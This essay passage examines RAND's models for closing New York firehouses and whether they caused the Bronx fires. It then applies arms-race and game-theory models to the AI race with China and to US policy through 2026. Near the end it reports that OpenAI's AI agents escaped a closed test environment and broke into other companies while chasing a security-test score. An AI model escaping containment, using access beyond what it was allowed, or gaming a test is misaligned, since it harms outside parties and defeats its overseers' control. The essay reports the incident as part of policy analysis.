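The constant $c$ depends on the street plan and on how the companies are spread out. For companies scattered at random in a city with a grid of streets, it can be worked out exactly. The places within a drive of $r$ miles form a diamond with an area of $2r^2$ square miles, and the chance that there is no company inside it is $e^{-2r^2N/A}$. Adding up these chances over all distances gives the average drive to the nearest company:

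$$D = \int_0^\infty e^{-2r^2N/A}\,dr = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}} \approx 0.63\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}}$$

$N$ includes only companies that are free when the alarm comes in. The table shows what happens when a city closes one of ten companies in a district of 40 square miles.

| Companies busy | Average drive with 10 companies | Average drive with 9 companies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 miles | 1.33 miles | 5% |
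| 4 | 1.63 miles | 1.78 miles | nearly 10% |
| 6 | 1.99 miles | 2.30 miles | 15% |

In *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, Kolesar (1975) estimated the average number of busy companies by multiplying the alarm rate by the total company time spent on each alarm. If a district with 10 companies has 8 alarms an hour, and each takes up half an hour of company time, 4 companies are busy on average. Closing one company's firehouse doesn't reduce the number of fires, so an average of 4 of the remaining 9 companies will be busy. A district with frequent fires therefore loses more from a closing than a quiet district with the same area and number of companies.

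Averages can understate this loss. If 10 companies are free half the time and only 2 are free the other half, the average is 6, and the rule gives a drive of 1.63 miles. But the drive is 1.26 miles in the quiet half and 2.82 in the busy half, which averages 2.04. Analysts can avoid most of this error by calculating busy and quiet hours separately. According to the Wallaces, RAND's staff did so, but simply assumed that the quiet-hour alarm rate was 40% of the peak rate. The Wallaces also say that the staff assumed two engines went to each alarm when the standard was still three, which would make companies look less busy than they were. The two-engine assumption was probably closer to the truth in districts where dispatchers had already begun to send fewer engines.

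To turn miles into minutes, Kolesar, Warren Walker and Jack Hausner pictured a fire engine as speeding up, cruising and slowing down. In *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) they used one formula for short trips, on which the driver never reaches cruising speed, and another for longer ones:

$$T = 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{a}} \quad \text{(short trips)} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{v}{a} + \frac{D}{v} \quad \text{(longer trips)}$$

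Here $a$ is the acceleration and $v$ the cruising speed. The team measured both by having crews time their trips, though some firefighters threw the stopwatches against firehouse walls. The Wallaces complain that 11 of the 15 units timed were in Lower Manhattan and that none was an engine. Wolfe replies that engines lacked odometers that could measure tenths of a mile, and that the researchers spared the busiest companies the extra work. The sample represented the South Bronx poorly. But researchers have since confirmed the formula in other cities, and MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus* reports that ISO, which rates fire protection for insurers, uses it.

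### Equal response times

In 1974 O'Hagan, by then fire commissioner, described in an affidavit how the department chose companies to close. Staff divided the city into 21 regions and sorted them into seven types by fire hazards and alarm patterns. They used a RAND allocation model to find areas where average response times were lower than in similar areas. Officials then picked companies within those areas after calculating how closings would affect distance, response time and workload.

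This procedure treated a short response time as a sign that an area had companies to spare. But the city had put firehouses close together in places such as the South Bronx because those places had many fires. The hazard types were supposed to allow for this by comparing areas only with similar ones. The Wallaces argue that the types were too crude, since they put East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale in one class despite large differences in housing and population density.

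The best way to divide fire companies between districts depends on the goal. Suppose two districts of 20 square miles each share 10 free companies, and one has eight times as many alarms as the other. With 5 companies in each, the average drive is 1.26 miles in both. To minimize the average drive per alarm, however, the city should put 8 companies in the busy district and 2 in the quiet one. The average drive is then 1.00 mile in the busy district and 1.99 miles in the quiet one, or 1.11 miles per alarm across both.

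People in the quiet district might reasonably object to waiting twice as long, and the square-root rule cannot determine whether the longer wait is fair. Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, published a model in 1976 that let officials choose a balance between the two goals. The model made the choice explicit, but officials still had to decide how much protection each district deserved.

### Who closed the firehouses?

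City Hall decided how much money to save, and the fire department, with RAND's help, decided where to cut. The table combines the accounts of Green and Kolesar, Wolfe, and the Wallaces.

| Date | What happened | Who decided | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | Six companies disbanded, seven moved | Lindsay wanted savings; he and his fire commissioner announced the changes, and O'Hagan, as chief, carried them out | Allocation model |
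| December 1974 | Eight companies closed | Mayor Abraham Beame had announced twelve; O'Hagan persuaded him to accept eight, along with cuts to support units | Allocation model |
| July 1975 | 21 companies closed, all reopened within about two weeks | O'Hagan, during the city's budget crisis | Allocation and siting models |
| November 1975 | Seven companies closed, none in the Bronx | O'Hagan, during the same crisis | Allocation and siting models |

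The siting model was a separate program that helped officials choose between firehouses within an area. It calculated the travel time to each alarm box as if every company were in its firehouse, which was a serious weakness in districts where many were out on calls.

The modellers reported in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975) that the 1972 closings and moves, together with smaller responses to less serious alarms, saved over $5 million a year. This was a little more than 1% of the department's $375 million budget, but about ten times what the fire project cost.

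The journalist Joe Flood wrote the best-known critical account of these decisions, *The Fires* (2010). In an article that Benjamin reposted as *Why the Bronx burned (Joe Flood 2010)*, Flood writes that RAND recommended closing 13 companies in 1972 and opening seven. The 13 seem to be the six disbanded companies plus the seven that moved. Some of the moves took protection away from poor districts. For example, one backup engine in the Bronx became a new company more than a mile away. But a backup ladder company became Ladder 58 at the same address, so its neighbours lost no protection, and Manhattan lost four companies.

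Flood also says that O'Hagan's staff overrode the models to protect influential neighbourhoods. He quotes Elmer Chapman, a retired chief who had run the department's planning bureau, as saying that nobody could get away with closing a firehouse down the block from a judge's home. Officials could instead skip down the list to a company in a poorer neighbourhood. Rae Archibald, who worked at RAND and later for the department, recalled that O'Hagan would have the analysts rerun and check results he didn't like. Wolfe replies that Chapman believes he was misquoted, and that repeated runs are a normal part of simulation. She also cites a Queens assemblyman's 1972 letter asking the mayor to save a firehouse in Rockaway, which closed five days later. Green and Kolesar accept that some of the considerations were "overtly political", though they don't say which closings these affected. If officials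 did skip companies on the list, they chose some of the closings themselves, and critics can't blame the models for all of them.

The models also helped the city in court. Opponents asked a federal judge to stop the 1974 closings, arguing that they discriminated by race. In *Towns v. Beame*, Cannella (1974) assumed for the sake of argument that seven of the eight areas were home mainly to minorities, though he doubted that more than five were. The city therefore had to show that it had chosen the areas by racially neutral criteria. Cannella accepted that it had relied only on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data", and refused to delay the closings. He said it wasn't his job to judge whether the cuts were wise, so his ruling doesn't show that the models were sound. Even if the data were racially neutral, officials had chosen to compare response times rather than, say, the number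 of homes lost.

### The charge that the closings spread the fires

The Wallaces obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and spent years campaigning against the closings. By 1978 they had concluded that the cuts had set off an epidemic of building fires and sped up an epidemic of abandonment. In their account, late or inadequate responses let fires destroy more homes, landlords abandoned damaged blocks, empty buildings drew more fires, and both problems spread to neighbouring streets. This model was also borrowed, in this case from the study of contagious disease. Unlike the planners who had called slums diseased, the Wallaces wanted to protect the residents' homes, and they made predictions that others could check.

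They also accuse the city of trying to drive poor residents out. They cite Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, who in 1976 proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant concentrating service cuts in districts that were already losing people. They found that RAND's staff had sent fire data to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon. Moynihan used such data in a 1970 memo, in which he described fires as a sign of "social pathology" and suggested a period of "benign neglect" on race. The correspondence shows how easily people could turn fire data into a judgment about residents. It doesn't show that anyone chose which firehouses to close in order to empty a neighbourhood, and the first closings came more than three years before Starr's proposal.

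Flood puts more weight on ambition and misplaced faith in numbers. He accepts that poverty and old, overcrowded housing were already causing more fires, but argues that the closings helped turn a problem into a disaster. He says nearby companies that stayed open fought up to four times as many fires after the cuts. Wolfe objects that such counts give a rubbish bin fire the same weight as a tenement fire, and don't show what would have happened without the closings.

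The modellers disputed the charge. In 1980 the Wallaces questioned the RAND team's professional responsibility and competence in a note in *Management Science*, *Rand-HUD Fire Models*. Four of the modellers replied in the same issue. Wolfe, citing page 429 of the exchange, says the Wallaces had projected 340 fire deaths for 1976, when 289 people died. She also cites a study that found 5.4 deaths per thousand building fires from 1972 to 1978, compared with 6.1 from 1958 to 1971.

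The missed forecast counts against the Wallaces. The number of deaths per fire is less useful, because it could fall even if they were right. If closings led to more fires, deaths and fires would both rise, and the ratio might not change. Total deaths are harder to reconcile with their account, since they peaked in 1970, two years before the first closings, but they don't show how many families lost their homes in fires that killed nobody.

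### Other causes of the fires

Alarms had already more than tripled, from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, so the closings cannot have started the rise. Building fires kept increasing, by about 20% in the city and 28% in the Bronx between 1969 and 1976. This increase fits the Wallaces' theory, but it would also fit a district that was losing jobs, tenants and landlords for other reasons. The Bronx lost nearly 303,000 residents between 1970 and 1980.

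Nobody knows how many of the fires were deliberate. Flood puts arson below 7% of fires even at its worst, in the late 1970s. In 1977, however, a chief named Francis Cruthers estimated that investigating every building fire would show 25% to 40% to be arson. Fire marshals had confirmed only about 3,600 to 4,600 cases a year. Flood himself says the city had gutted the marshals' programme, so the low count of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that arson was rare. He attributes much of the arson to no-questions-asked insurance for landlords and special welfare payments to people who had lost their homes.

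The city was also cutting fire protection in ways unrelated to where the companies were. Flood reports that the city reduced inspections by 70%, and a firefighter in Brooklyn recalled that a quarter to a third of the hydrants didn't work. The number of uniformed firefighters fell from more than 14,300 in 1970 to about 11,500 in 1975. RAND's analysts wanted to match staffing to the evening peak in alarms, but the firefighters' union blocked every version of that plan.

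To separate the effect of the closings from all this, a researcher would have to compare districts that lost companies with similar districts that kept theirs. The selection procedure makes that difficult because staff looked for areas with unusually short response times, and many of those areas had a lot of companies because they had a lot of fires. If fires increased there after 1972, the cause may have been the closings or whatever had already made these areas dangerous.

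Officials used the models to choose areas and companies for cuts, so it is reasonable to hold the models partly responsible for where the cuts fell. The models also made the cuts easier to defend. But City Hall decided the size of the cuts, and the department would have had to make closures even without the models. No one has shown what share of the burned buildings would have survived under a different list of closings, so claims that the models caused the Bronx fires go well beyond the evidence.

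The modellers' own accounts mostly judge the project by whether the city used its work, so they don't fill this gap. Green and Kolesar point to savings, prizes and the many cities that adopted the models. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, looks for the technical and nontechnical factors behind the project's "high impact". Walker (1981), in *Models in the Policy Process*, held that a policy study cannot be a success if it has no influence on decisions. The fire project clearly influenced decisions, but that would be true even if the closings had done great harm.

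Walker acknowledged that the early work was narrow. He wrote that studies had typically focused on one or two things that analysts could count, such as travel time to fires, even though public decisions have many objectives, including some that officials never state. He recommended a scorecard that lists each effect in its own units and lets officials decide how to weigh them. For a firehouse, the scorecard might list minutes of travel, homes lost and hours worked by each crew.

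New York still used response time decades later. When the department drew up a list of 20 companies to close in 2011, its three criteria included the average response times of the first and second companies to arrive, according to the fire officers' union, the UFOA.

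## Arms-race models and the AI race with China

Arms-race models describe how governments respond to one another's weapons purchases. The analysts who modelled New York's fire engines didn't have to consider such responses, because a fire doesn't react when a city moves a firehouse. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for arms races during the First World War, and AI researchers have since built race models of their own. American politicians and executives now describe AI as a race with China, often as a reason to avoid regulating it. Most of them use the word "race" without the models, but the models help in judging whether their conclusions follow from there being a race.

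### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist who worked on the mathematics of weather. He was also a Quaker, and he started on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that few people recognised the importance of this work until a publisher brought out *Arms and Insecurity* in 1960, seven years after Richardson's death. Its central equations are

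$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - \alpha x + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - \beta y + h$$

$x$ and $y$ are the arms of two countries, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those arms grow. The numbers $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue terms $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much the expense of a country's existing arms slows further growth. The grievances $g$ and $h$ lead a country to arm even if its rival has no arms.

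Growth stops when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at

$$x_0 = \frac{\beta g + kh}{\alpha\beta - kl} \qquad\qquad y_0 = \frac{lg + \alpha h}{\alpha\beta - kl}$$

The two countries settle at these levels only if $\alpha\beta > kl$, so that fatigue outweighs reaction. If reaction is 0.5, fatigue 1 and grievance 1 on both sides, each country settles at $1.5/0.75 = 2$ units of arms. If reaction is 1.5 instead, the condition fails and both countries' arms grow without limit. The table shows each country's arms when both start with none.

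| Years | Reaction 0.5 | Reaction 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 22 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 295 |

In the first year, the two cases would look almost the same. The condition also depends on both countries' reactions, so one country that reacts weakly can prevent a runaway race. If one has a reaction of 1.5 and the other 0.5, they settle at 10 and 6 units respectively, which is still expensive.

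Satisfied countries can still end up in an arms race. Suppose reaction is 1.5 and fatigue is 1, but both grievances are −1, meaning each side is satisfied. Arms then shrink if both countries start with fewer than 2 units and grow without limit if both start with more. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggression "is really only defensiveness".

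Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. If the two alliances reacted alike, the yearly growth of their combined defence budgets should rise in a straight line with the budgets themselves. The total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The points for yearly growth against the total lay so close to a line that Richardson called the fit "marvelously good", though there were only four of them. Smith adds that spending would have grown in much the same way if each country's arms industry had pushed it up without regard to the enemy, or if both sides had been responding to a third country.

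Later researchers have found limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons. Richardson meant the equations as a warning. He said they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so people could prove them wrong by thinking and acting differently.

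Applying the equations to AI requires defining $x$ and $y$. Governments could count battleships and missiles, but James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that there is so little agreement about which AI statistics matter that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Fatigue is also hard to identify. A battleship only costs money, while a company with a better AI model can sell access to it and raise funds for the next one. If success funds further growth, fatigue may be close to zero, and by Richardson's condition almost any reaction would then be enough to cause a runaway race.

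### Developers who trade safety for speed

The countries in Richardson's model react without calculating. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes AI developers who calculate carefully and still put everyone in danger. The paper assumes that the first truly capable AI would be so powerful that being first would matter most.

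In the model, $n$ teams compete to build an AI. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

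Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all choose the same $s$. Each then has a $1/n$ chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ improves its chance by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss:

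$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,se = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. Halving the enmity $e$ removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. Armstrong and his colleagues therefore suggested building trust, merging projects and choosing technical approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time.

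They also found, to their surprise, that information increases the risk. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. When all capabilities are known, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so it cuts corners when a rival is close behind.

The model does not include a government that could regulate the teams. If a law required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9 and all of them obeyed, each would have the same chance of winning as before, and the risk would fall from 50% or 80% to 10%. A rule that binds only some of the teams would put those teams behind. So whether the race is a good argument against regulation depends on who the regulation covers and whether those it doesn't cover are really racing.

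### When the prize may harm the winner

The teams in Armstrong's model can't decline to build. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, considered players who can. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she compared a classic arms race with races in which what the players build may destroy them. In her example, each of two sides has ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's ten. A disaster leaves both with nothing. The table gives the average result for one side.

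| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Neither builds | It builds alone | Only the rival builds | Both build | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | Don't build |

With no chance of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building regardless of what the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. At a 50% chance of disaster, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each side wants to hold back if the other will. With Grace's numbers, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 45%, and above 90% a side shouldn't build even if its rival does.

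These percentages come from invented payoffs, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, gives a general formula. If winning is worth $W$ and a disaster costs $D$, building alone stops paying when the risk exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. People who value the outcomes differently can therefore be in different games at the same time. A founder who expects fame and a fortune from winning may put $W$ much higher than the public does, and so may have reason to hurry at a 20% risk even when everyone else has reason to want a halt. Grace warned in Time in 2023 that talk of an arms race helps such people pursue their own interests.

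The essay responds to two defenders of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that a country whose rival secretly builds a controllable AI has no way to retaliate. The essay correctly points out that the formula for the threshold doesn't include how bad losing would be, but it understates how much the fear of losing matters. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. At a 50% risk in Grace's example, a side should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. If losing were even worse, it would need to trust its rival more to hold back. An analyst for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects states to race even when catastrophe is likely, because they see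 defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse.

Grace also tried a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. She set the chance that an AI built without safety work would cause doom at only 7% and assumed that the rival put all its effort into speed. The best choice in the model was still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a better chance of winning. Grace says her models probably aren't very good. They do show that knowing the other side is racing isn't enough to determine what a selfish player should do.

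People often object that companies are obviously racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers that companies could be racing even if it isn't in their interest, just as chess champions can play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She prefers to compare the situation to several cities, each hurrying to drag a large wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. An onlooker can see the cities hurrying but can't tell from this what is inside the horses.

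### How the race reached Washington

In 2017 China's government announced its goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a data scandal at Facebook, he warned them that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

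The idea soon affected policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and that the government tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Some of its officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI might dominate permanently.

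President Trump's advisers still described AI as a race with China but defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to learn to do without them. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agrees, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, wants stricter export controls. People have thus used the race model to argue for opposite trade policies, much as Thomas Paine and John Adams used the model of a machine to argue for opposite constitutions.

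Transformer's article argues a case as well as telling a history, and its writer co-wrote a paper criticising the race story. But the financial interests it describes are easy to see. Scale AI, whose chief executive told Congress that China was outspending America on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, and cited the need to beat China as a reason for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules. As with "blight", it is hard to tell how far the arms-race comparison shaped these requests and how far it only helped win support for them.

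### The campaign against state AI laws

Opponents of regulation used the race with China as an argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on the argument that the United States had to compete with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a lobbyist who said that a "state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements that told voters not to let China get the upper hand. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, wanted to "outrace" China in innovation and avoid European-style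 rules.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Many of the senators who voted to remove it believed that the US was in an AI race with China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that a country behind China in AI would "fall behind everywhere". Other senators wanted to keep state laws that protected children or stopped people from imitating musicians' voices. The vote shows that senators could believe in the race and still reject the moratorium once they could name the laws they would lose.

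Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan declared a race for "global dominance" and compared it to the space race. It called for cutting "red tape", building data centres faster and discouraging states from passing AI laws. It also told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risks. It is hard to see how those deletions would help against China, which suggests that the administration used the race to justify some policies it wanted for other reasons.

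### No finish line, and more than one contest

The space race ended, for most purposes, when Americans walked on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing for the website Lawfare, argue that the AI race has no comparable endpoint. New weapons have always spread to other countries able to make them, so a lead brings only a temporary advantage. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into lasting submission. They think politicians who have this kind of victory in mind should say so openly.

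They also think that a leader's advances can help its competitors catch up. Google researchers published the design on which today's language models are based in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If followers learn this much from leaders, a leader that slows down out of caution also slows its followers to some extent, so it loses less of its lead than it would in a footrace.

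The argument works less well for advantages that depend on factories. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking for decades. They doubt that self-improving AI could turn a short lead into a permanent one, because returns usually diminish and energy and hardware would become bottlenecks. This doubt is the weakest point in their case. Two weeks after their essay appeared, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. If a lead of a few months could compound, the race might have something like a finish line after all, though a country that crossed it with a system it couldn't control would gain very little.

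Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sets aside the question of whether "race" is the right word. He asks what would have to be true for a country to gain security by giving up safety rules, and finds three assumptions:

- a lead will last
- rules slow innovation down considerably
- the extra speed makes the country safer on balance

His first objection is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His second is that clear rules can help companies, because uncertainty about liability holds them back. He argues that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. His third objection is that rivals and terrorists can use the same unsafe systems.

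His case against the second assumption is the weakest. Well-designed rules may help, but most of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns pollution, and electric carmakers also received large subsidies. The case for deregulation is also poorly supported, because its defenders rarely estimate how much a given rule would delay companies. A law that requires companies to report accidents and a law that bans large models would slow them by very different amounts, but someone who thinks only about the race sees both as obstacles. Arbel and Tokson want officials to weigh costs and benefits as they do for medicines, cars and toxic chemicals.

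Other critics ask who is racing, and for what. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who borrowed "arms race" to describe evolution in 1979, specified that the racers were lineages of foxes and rabbits, not individual animals. Writers on AI often switch between companies and countries without saying so. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge's Bennett School published an anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), with essays by diplomats, economists and a former Japanese foreign minister. A companion essay, the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), suggests that a few large companies are competing for market share and that people mistake this for a contest between nations. Many countries can gain from AI at once, as they can from electricity. For Britain or Vietnam, choosing a side may matter less than deciding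 which parts of the supply chain to secure and getting businesses to use the technology well.

China's plans fit this description better than they fit a race to AGI. Its main programme, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The country's chief planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals.

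The belief in a race can help bring one about. Arbel and Tokson describe a "security dilemma", in which each country takes the other's precautions as a threat and responds in kind. This is Richardson's reaction term, and his point about contented countries applies, since neither side needs hostile intent. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

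### The case for calling it a race

The critics have shown that "race" poorly describes much of what is happening, but some of the rivalry is real. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts most of the race story but still agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

The evidence for an arms race is strongest for chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that the most important years for AI would probably fall within that period. He saw no reason to give China's industry "a giant boost" during that time, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Chips can be counted, the lead has lasted, and one country can at least partly withhold them from another. This is close to what Richardson had in mind. The evidence supports export controls, but it has little bearing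 on safety rules at home, because a law that makes American companies test their models doesn't help a Chinese factory produce better chips.

Armed forces also have a reason to hurry. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, whose goals don't fully match their users'. His claim about speed is plausible for drones, but his claim about risk is a guess about the kind of risk in Grace's table. A commander who moves fast could still lose if his own weapons behave unpredictably.

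Chinese developers also clearly want the capabilities that American developers have. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own on the answers. This is good evidence of rivalry, but it also illustrates the critics' point that knowledge leaks quickly, since the companies could learn from Anthropic's models without repeating all the work behind them.

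Many politicians think these facts rule out a halt. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said America could not stop AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to stay ahead of China, but thought the companies should be accountable for what they create. Bessent's position is easier to defend, because a government can believe it is in a race and still hold its own companies responsible, as it does with companies that build fighter aircraft.

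### From "race" to "pace"

In 2026, some of the people leading the AI race began to talk about slowing down. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide agreement to pause or slow development of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The company did not offer to stop alone. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's explanation that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

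On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to improve their score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said afterwards that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

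A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the number of signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 a few days after that. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to control the speed of automated AI research. As Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

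The request makes sense if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other will too. Tools for checking on a rival raise that confidence. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model had no agreement to check, so a team that learned a rival was close could respond only by cutting more corners.

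Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm "has time to keep up". He still used the vocabulary of racing, warning of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial pressure and saying that Anthropic had always wanted a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry gave a hostile response by the following Monday (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

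Armstrong's model provides a reasonable argument for combining a slowdown with chip controls. In the version where everyone knows everyone's strength, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But chip controls may also make the rivals more hostile. If they increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Nobody can measure either number for the United States and China, so we can't use the model to tell whether Amodei's combination would help, but it does give him a reason to consider both effects.

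Other critics attacked his position as front-runner. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains if everyone agrees to slow down. Karpf proposed taking the decision away from the industry. Bauschard asked what it means to lead in AI, on which abilities and for how long, and why anyone should assume that the United States would control a system powerful enough to decide the contest. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in a state-run newspaper said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both aimed to contain China.

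Anthropic's behaviour gave its critics some support. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding in November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. However, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Amodei disclosed at the end of that month that Anthropic had delayed a training run.

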